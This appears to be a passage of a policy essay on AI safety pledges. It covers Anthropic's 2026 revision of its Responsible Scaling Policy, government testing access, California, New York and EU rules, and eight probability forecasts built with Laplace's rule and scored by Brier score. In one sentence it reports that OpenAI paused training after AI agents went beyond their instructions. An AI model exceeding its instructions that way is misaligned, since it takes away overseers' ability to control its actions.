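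From 2023, Anthropic described its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This implied that the company would pause if it lacked them. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the promise.

The Anthropic (2026) announcement gives three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and one company could not meet the highest security standards alone. On security, Anthropic cited RAND, a research institute, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued in the policy that if it stopped while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and less careful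 developers might take the lead.

In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but moves the more demanding security standards to its recommendations for the industry. It also promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments".

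Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. Since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They still see the change as a loss, because a company would face a scandal for breaking a public promise to pause, but probably not for publishing a report that admits high risk and then releasing the model anyway. Other companies might also cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

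On balance, Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. Critics quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that safety commitments from any AI company were now worthless. Both views have some force. Anthropic published its reasons, as the Seoul commitments required of a company that changes its approach. But it was the first company to write down a promise to pause, and by the definitions used here it reversed that promise before reaching the thresholds at which it would have been hardest to keep.

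Anthropic has kept some of the smaller promises. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits to a few lapses in the policy's first year, including a round of tests finished three days late. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated way of finding weaknesses in its filters, nearly three months early. This was one of its new non-binding goals, and Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

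On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards, and said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). News reports disagree about whether the company is delaying the model's release, as Johnson and Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) describe, or its training, as ABC News reports (2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Delaying training would be the stronger step, because a company can misuse or lose a model that it has not released.

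The announcement shows that a company can hold back a model without having promised to. Anthropic had added a sentence to its policy in April saying it remained free to do so. But Amodei set the length of the delay and will decide when it ends, so no outsider can say whether he has kept to it. The same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed principles for legislation. Williams and Freund had argued in March that a company that blames its competitors for its own retreat should press harder for laws that bind them all.

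Other companies also revised their frameworks in 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

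### Access for governments, and the New Delhi pledges

At Bletchley in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the British institute pre-release access by late April 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute later that year, and three more developers followed in May 2026.

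Early access under the US executive order of June 2026 is also voluntary, but the government can pressure companies in other ways. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice. Companies are likely to keep a promise of access when the government can block their products, but the public cannot easily check whether they do. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement.

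Companies promised much less at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. A group of them pledged to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments can plan for changes in jobs and skills, and to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultures. Both pledges are useful to poorer countries, but neither requires a company to hold back a model.

### Pledges that became law

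Several legislatures have drawn on the companies' frameworks, much as governments turned earlier recommendations on cybercrime into a treaty. Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules. This is the best evidence that the voluntary promises mattered, because lawmakers could require a kind of document that companies had already shown they could write.

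The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send a framework to the EU's AI Office and to set "measurable" risk levels, including at least one their models have not yet reached. That is stricter than the Seoul text and would rule out much of the wording that SaferAI criticised. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

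California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duty, as METR quotes it, is that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The words "comply with" make a company's own promises legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. For the smallest company covered, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue, a fifteenth of the EU's 3 per cent.

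These laws may also discourage ambitious promises, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it or to keep its bolder promises elsewhere. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, which it rewrote two months later.

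Outside audits could limit this problem by showing whether companies keep even their modest promises. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require large developers to have annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

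## Forecasting the AI pledges from the earlier record

Illinois's auditors will not begin work until 2028, so for now we can only estimate which AI pledges will last. The sixteen promises from the early 2000s are a starting point, though they are few and differ from AI pledges in several ways.

### From a record to a probability

The method has five steps:

1. Put the pledge in one of the five classes (body, continue, outcome, money or control), according to what the signatories would have to do to keep it.
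2. Count how many early promises in that class governments fully implemented. Partly implemented promises count as not kept.
3. Turn the count into a probability, the base rate.
4. Raise or lower the base rate for stated differences between the AI pledge and the early promises.
5. Write down a deadline and the evidence that will settle the forecast.

For the third step, the obvious choice is the share of promises that governments kept, but this works badly in small samples. Governments kept neither of the two promises about money, and a probability of zero would mean they could never keep one. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, avoids this:

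probability = (kept + 1) / (total + 2)

The rule in effect adds one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken one to the record. If governments had kept four promises out of four, it would give 5/6, or 83 per cent. If they had kept none out of three, it would give 1/5, or 20 per cent.

The formula assumes that governments keep promises of a given class with a fixed but unknown probability p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before any cases are examined. If governments kept k of n promises, each value of p is then weighted in proportion to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), and the weighted average of p is (k + 1) / (n + 2). The formula also treats the promises as independent and equally hard to keep, which is only roughly true here.

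| Class | Kept | Base rate | Range with an 80% chance of containing p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 4 of 5 | 71% | 49% to 91% |
| Continue | 2 of 4 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| Outcome | 1 of 3 | 40% | 14% to 68% |
| Money | 0 of 2 | 25% | 3% to 54% |
| Control | 0 of 2 | 25% | 3% to 54% |

The ranges are wide because the record is short. With 80 kept promises out of 100, the rule would give 79 per cent, and the two imaginary cases would hardly change the estimate.

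The fourth step is easiest to do with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 71 per cent is odds of about 2.5. Multiplying those odds by 0.4 gives about 1, which is a probability of about 50 per cent. No multiplier can push a probability below 0 or above 100 per cent. The multipliers used here are judgements, so a forecast with a very large or very small one depends more on judgement than on the early record.

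The fifth step rules out some pledges. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Outsiders could hardly check this, because armed forces don't publish how they make such decisions, and "involved" could mean choosing every target or only approving a list.

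Forecasting questions about treaties are easier to settle. One example is Manifold's prediction market on a proposed treaty, *Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty*. Under its rules, a country that signs without ratifying does not count, and the outcome is based on the treaty depositary's records.

### Eight forecasts

| Forecast | Deadline | Evidence | Class and base rate | Odds multiplier | Probability |
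|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2027 Geneva summit issues a declaration that the United States endorses | 31 July 2027 | The host's official list of endorsers | Body, 71% | 0.4 | 50% |
| At least three more AI summits take place, counting Geneva | 31 December 2030 | Host governments' announcements | Continue, 50% | 2 | 67% |
| The United States and China hold at least two rounds of their AI dialogue | 31 December 2027 | Statements by both governments | Body, 71% | 0.6 | 60% |
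| At least two of the six remaining Seoul signatories publish safety frameworks | 31 December 2027 | METR's list of frameworks | Body, 71% | 1/6 | 29% |
| At least four of the six companies in the 2026 White House accord name an outside auditor | 30 September 2027 | Company publications | Body, 71% | 1/4 | 38% |
| A Seoul signatory cancels a model or delays it by 30 days or more, and gives a threshold in its own framework as the reason | 31 December 2027 | A company statement | Control, 25% | 1.5 | 33% |
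| At least three governments pay a total of $100 million into a new shared fund for AI in poorer countries | 31 December 2028 | The fund's accounts | Money, 25% | 0.5 | 14% |
| A treaty containing commitments from an AI summit declaration enters into force | 31 December 2030 | The depositary's records | Control, 25% | 0.1 | 3% |

Some of these are not strictly promises. The United States never undertook to endorse a text in Geneva, and the governments in New Delhi named no sum for poorer countries. In these cases, the class depends on what someone would have to do for the forecast to come true. Publishing a framework or naming an auditor does not create a new institution, but the signatory can do it alone and without giving up much, as with convening a meeting. Holding back a model is in the control class because the company gives up something valuable.

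### Summits and talks

All four summits so far produced a declaration, and the United States endorsed three of them. The rule of succession applied to this record gives an 83 per cent chance that Geneva will produce a declaration and a 67 per cent chance that the United States will endorse it, or 56 per cent for both. This record is more relevant to the question than the early promises, and it accounts for most of the reduction from 71 per cent.

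The rest of the cut reflects the present US administration, which has endorsed only one of two summit texts. In June 2026 it rejected a global framework for AI and presented its own Declaration on AI Opportunity at a meeting of the Pax Silica group, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Swiss hosts may not want a declaration either. The Federal Council's stated aim is to develop "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). But Washington could endorse a text as undemanding as New Delhi's without giving anything up. If the Swiss government proposed firm rules on testing models, the probability would fall well below 50 per cent.

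The forecast that the summits will continue starts at 50 per cent, because governments kept up their police cooperation but eventually dropped the customs ban. The odds then double to 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent, because the Swiss government has fixed a date and a budget for the 2027 summit and the United Arab Emirates is set to host in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026). If both take place, only one more summit would be needed by the end of 2030.

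The series' own record gives a slightly lower figure. Three summits have followed the first, so the rule gives the next one a 4/5 chance of happening. The chance rises to 5/6 for the one after that and 6/7 for the third, provided each earlier summit happens. The chance that all three happen is therefore 57 per cent, before allowing for the hosts already in place. The series is most likely to end because governments decide that the UN's dialogue on AI is enough, much as the DOT Force gave way to a UN body in 2002.

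The Chinese and American governments agreed to establish an AI dialogue during Xi's state visit in September 2026. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also mentions a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A deadline at the end of 2027 leaves more than a year for delays.

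Trump's attitude is the main reason for lowering the odds. Days after the visit, he said, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Disputes over chips could also interrupt the talks. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China the same week the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

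### What companies will do

The six Seoul signatories without any framework have already missed the deadline, so the 71 per cent base rate is far too high for them. In roughly the year before March 2026, none of the eight signatories without a full framework (these six plus IBM and Samsung) published one. By the rule of succession, each company therefore has a 10 per cent chance of publishing per year, or 17 per cent from March 2026 to the end of 2027. If the six companies decide independently, the chance that at least two will publish is 27 per cent, and the chance that all six will is far below 1 per cent. The final forecast for at least two is slightly higher than 27 per cent because European law now requires the developers of the most capable models to write such documents, though they need only send them to regulators.

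The promise to hire auditors is newer. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies are to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Some companies were already taking some of these steps.

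Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Companies could also hire auditors without naming them. The 16 companies that made the 2023 White House commitments earned an average of 53 per cent of the possible points. If each of the six had a 53 per cent chance of naming an auditor, the chance that at least four would do so would be 40 per cent, close to the forecast of 38. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which gives large developers a reason to choose an auditor by then.

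Companies already hold back models over safety concerns. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. Anthropic announced its six-week delay two months later. If the forecast were only about whether a signatory would delay a model for safety reasons by the end of 2027, the answer would almost certainly be yes.

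The harder part is whether a company will name a threshold from its framework. The OpenAI statement that Beaumont quotes refers to a "bar" but not to any threshold in the company's framework, and Anthropic's chief executive set the terms of its delay himself. Models are improving quickly, so more of them will reach the thresholds, and California can fine a company that ignores its own framework. But a company that names a threshold gives regulators a reason to check whether it respected that threshold in earlier releases, and many thresholds are vague enough for a company to deny that a model has reached them. The reasons for raising the probability seem somewhat stronger, so the multiplier is 1.5.

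### Money and treaties

The World Bank's Digital Development Partnership, the nearest existing example of a shared fund, has raised $50 million since 2017. The forecast requires governments to pay twice that sum in just over two years. It counts payments rather than pledges because the Digital Solidarity Fund received less than its supporters pledged. The American and Chinese governments, which have the most to offer, prefer to promote their own countries' technology.

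The Digital Solidarity Fund is not in the record, because governments only welcomed it. Counting it as a third failure would lower the base rate to 20 per cent and the forecast to 11 per cent. A UN task force will report on digital finance in 2027. Its report could lead to a new fund, but the task force before the Tunis summit did not lead to one with any large donors.

Interest in an AI treaty has grown. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions, like the UN climate convention. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) also reports that more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for binding government oversight of the most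 advanced models. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain's prime minister wants to broker a worldwide agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

Time is a greater obstacle to a treaty on AI than any one government's opposition. UN members took five years to get from creating a negotiating committee on cybercrime to adopting a treaty, and two years later it has only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. If they created a committee on AI in 2027 and worked at the same pace, they would adopt a text in 2032. A small group of willing governments could move faster, especially if their treaty needed only five ratifications, as the Budapest Convention did. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not count toward this forecast, because its negotiators started work before the Bletchley summit.

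### Where the analogy is weak

The early promises differ from the AI pledges in at least five ways, most of which raise some of the probabilities and lower others.

| Difference | Raises | Lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies make many of the pledges | A company holding back a model | Frameworks and auditors |
| The technology changes faster | A company holding back a model | A treaty |
| The United States and China are rivals in AI | Talks between the two | American endorsement of a summit text, a shared fund, a treaty |
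| Domestic law has arrived early | Frameworks and auditors | Companies naming their thresholds, a treaty |
| Company leaders are asking for regulation | A treaty, slightly | |

All sixteen early promises came from governments, which usually need everyone's consent to act at a summit. A company can act alone within days, but it may lose customers to a competitor if it stops work. A government loses nothing to its rivals by convening a meeting. Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories published frameworks, which gives an estimate of 59 per cent by the rule of succession, below the 71 per cent for governments on similarly easy promises. The companies' record on harder promises is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted short delays, but Anthropic dropped its standing promise to pause.

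The Geneva targets of 2003 still made sense in 2015, even though people had largely switched from internet cafés to mobile phones, but an AI pledge can be out of date within a year. Governments may be reluctant to put a threshold in a treaty if they would soon have to renegotiate it. Faster progress also brings incidents that draw attention to AI. A bad enough incident could sharply raise the probability of a treaty, and the early record contains nothing similar.

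The rivalry between the United States and China has no close parallel in the early cases. Governments at Tunis disagreed about American control of the root zone, but no country was competing with the United States to build a better one. Trump describes AI development as a race with a winner and a loser. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that it was too late to call for a halt, given this rivalry and the money companies stand to make. The rivalry lowers the treaty forecast more than any other difference in the table.

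Domestic law makes companies more likely to keep the pledge, but it also makes the pledge's own effect harder to judge. Governments took twelve years to get from a first recommendation on cybercrime to a treaty, but California made frameworks compulsory within 20 months of the Seoul summit. Companies covered by the law will therefore probably publish and follow some sort of framework. If they do, the law will deserve much of the credit, so a correct forecast would not show that the pledge mattered.

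In September 2026 the heads of major AI companies asked the United Nations to regulate their technology. Dario Amodei said that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). In the earlier disputes over internet governance, many companies opposed a larger role for the UN. The change raises the odds of a treaty only slightly, because the US government opposes one and would have to agree to rules for most of these companies.

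### How far the numbers move

The next table shows each forecast under four other assumptions, with the odds multipliers unchanged. The half-case prior, known as the Jeffreys prior, adds half a kept promise and half a broken one to the record instead of one of each. The sceptical prior adds one kept promise and three broken ones. In the "one case recoded" column, a single verdict in each class changes:

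- **Body:** the start of enhanced cooperation becomes "partly implemented".
- **Continue:** the WTO's customs ban becomes "implemented".
- **Money:** the grants that Canada, France and Italy made after Okinawa count as full compliance.
- **Control:** the American withdrawal from the root zone in 2016 counts as keeping the Tunis promise of an equal footing.

The changes to the money and control classes go beyond what the earlier codings support. They show how one success would change a record of none kept out of two. The last column treats all sixteen promises as a single class, of which seven were kept, giving a base rate of 44 per cent.

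| Forecast | Main | Half-case prior | Sceptical prior | One case recoded | No classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva declaration with US endorsement | 50% | 55% | 33% | 35% | 24% |
| Three more summits | 67% | 67% | 55% | 80% | 62% |
| US–China dialogue | 60% | 64% | 43% | 44% | 32% |
| Two more Seoul frameworks | 29% | 33% | 17% | 18% | 12% |
| Four named auditors | 38% | 43% | 24% | 25% | 17% |
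| Model held back at a threshold | 33% | 23% | 23% | 60% | 55% |
| $100 million shared fund | 14% | 9% | 9% | 33% | 29% |
| Treaty in force | 3% | 2% | 2% | 9% | 7% |

The forecast about a model being held back is the least stable. Recoding one case raises it from 33 to 60 per cent, because the early record for control contains only two promises, neither from a company. The forecasts on the Geneva declaration, the frameworks and the auditors are firmer than they look in the table, since the AI record gives similar figures without the early promises. The treaty forecast stays below 10 per cent in every column, but that depends on its multiplier of 0.1, and with a multiplier of 0.5 it would be 14 per cent, the same as the fund.

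### Published forecasts

The closest public forecasts concern treaties and new agencies. They come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, and are more than a year old. In July 2025 users gave a 19 per cent chance that the United States and China would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and 30 per cent by 2035 (Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024)). In August the 2030 figure was down to 16 per cent (Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*).

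Those figures are well above the 3 per cent given here, but the questions differ. Metaculus would count a treaty between the two countries alone, even if it contained nothing from a summit. The early record gives 25 per cent for the control class. Dividing the odds by three to account for the rivalry and the short time left gives 10 per cent. The remaining gap of six points is smaller than many of the changes in the sensitivity table.

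The figure was 35 per cent in December 2024 for a nearly identical Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, which asked whether the two countries would sign such a treaty before 2030. Signing is easier than becoming a party, since a government can sign and never ratify. Users may also have become more pessimistic in the seven months between the two figures, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

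Metaculus users were more hopeful about new institutions. In December 2024, 69 users gave an even chance that governments would establish an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, before 2030 (Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023)). In September 2025, users put the chance of a new international organisation for AI safety, with at least three G7 members, before 2029 at 46 per cent (Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025)).

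The method used here would give a base rate of 71 per cent for an organisation that studies AI safety, which belongs in the body class, and 25 per cent for an agency that inspects laboratories, because governments would have to give up control to it. Metaculus users gave both about 50 per cent. That is probably too high for the inspection agency, but it may be better than the base rate for the research organisation, since governments that already have a UN panel and a network of testing institutes have less reason to create another body.

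### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how close a probability came to what happened. The outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and the score is the square of the difference:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If three more summits take place by the end of 2030, the 67 per cent forecast scores (0.67 − 1)², or 0.11. If they don't, it scores 0.67², or 0.45. The overall score is the average of the scores for all eight forecasts. Someone who answered 50 per cent to everything would score 0.25.

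Each forecast should keep its original probability until it settles. Any later revision needs its own date and score. A missed deadline counts as a failure even if the event happens soon afterwards, so a Geneva summit postponed to the autumn of 2027 would count as 0.

Comparing the score with those of two other sets of forecasts, the unadjusted base rates and a flat 44 per cent for everything, would make it more informative. If the adjusted forecasts score better than the base rates, the adjustments helped. If the base rates score better than the flat 44 per cent, the division into classes helped. The Seoul frameworks will be the most severe test of the adjustments. If fewer than two of the six companies publish, the unadjusted 71 per cent will score 0.50 and the adjusted 29 per cent will score 0.08. If two or more publish, the scores will be reversed.

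Eight forecasts are too few to test the method well. Even if every probability in the table were exactly right, the expected score would be 0.19, and luck would typically move it by about 0.06 in either direction. A sound method could therefore do no better than always answering 50 per cent, which scores 0.25. With about thirty forecasts of this kind, luck would typically move the score by about 0.03, half the gap between 0.19 and 0.25. Partnership on AI has promised to track the commitments made at the AI summits, and its records could supply the other questions, provided that its staff list pledges with their deadlines before anyone knows the results.
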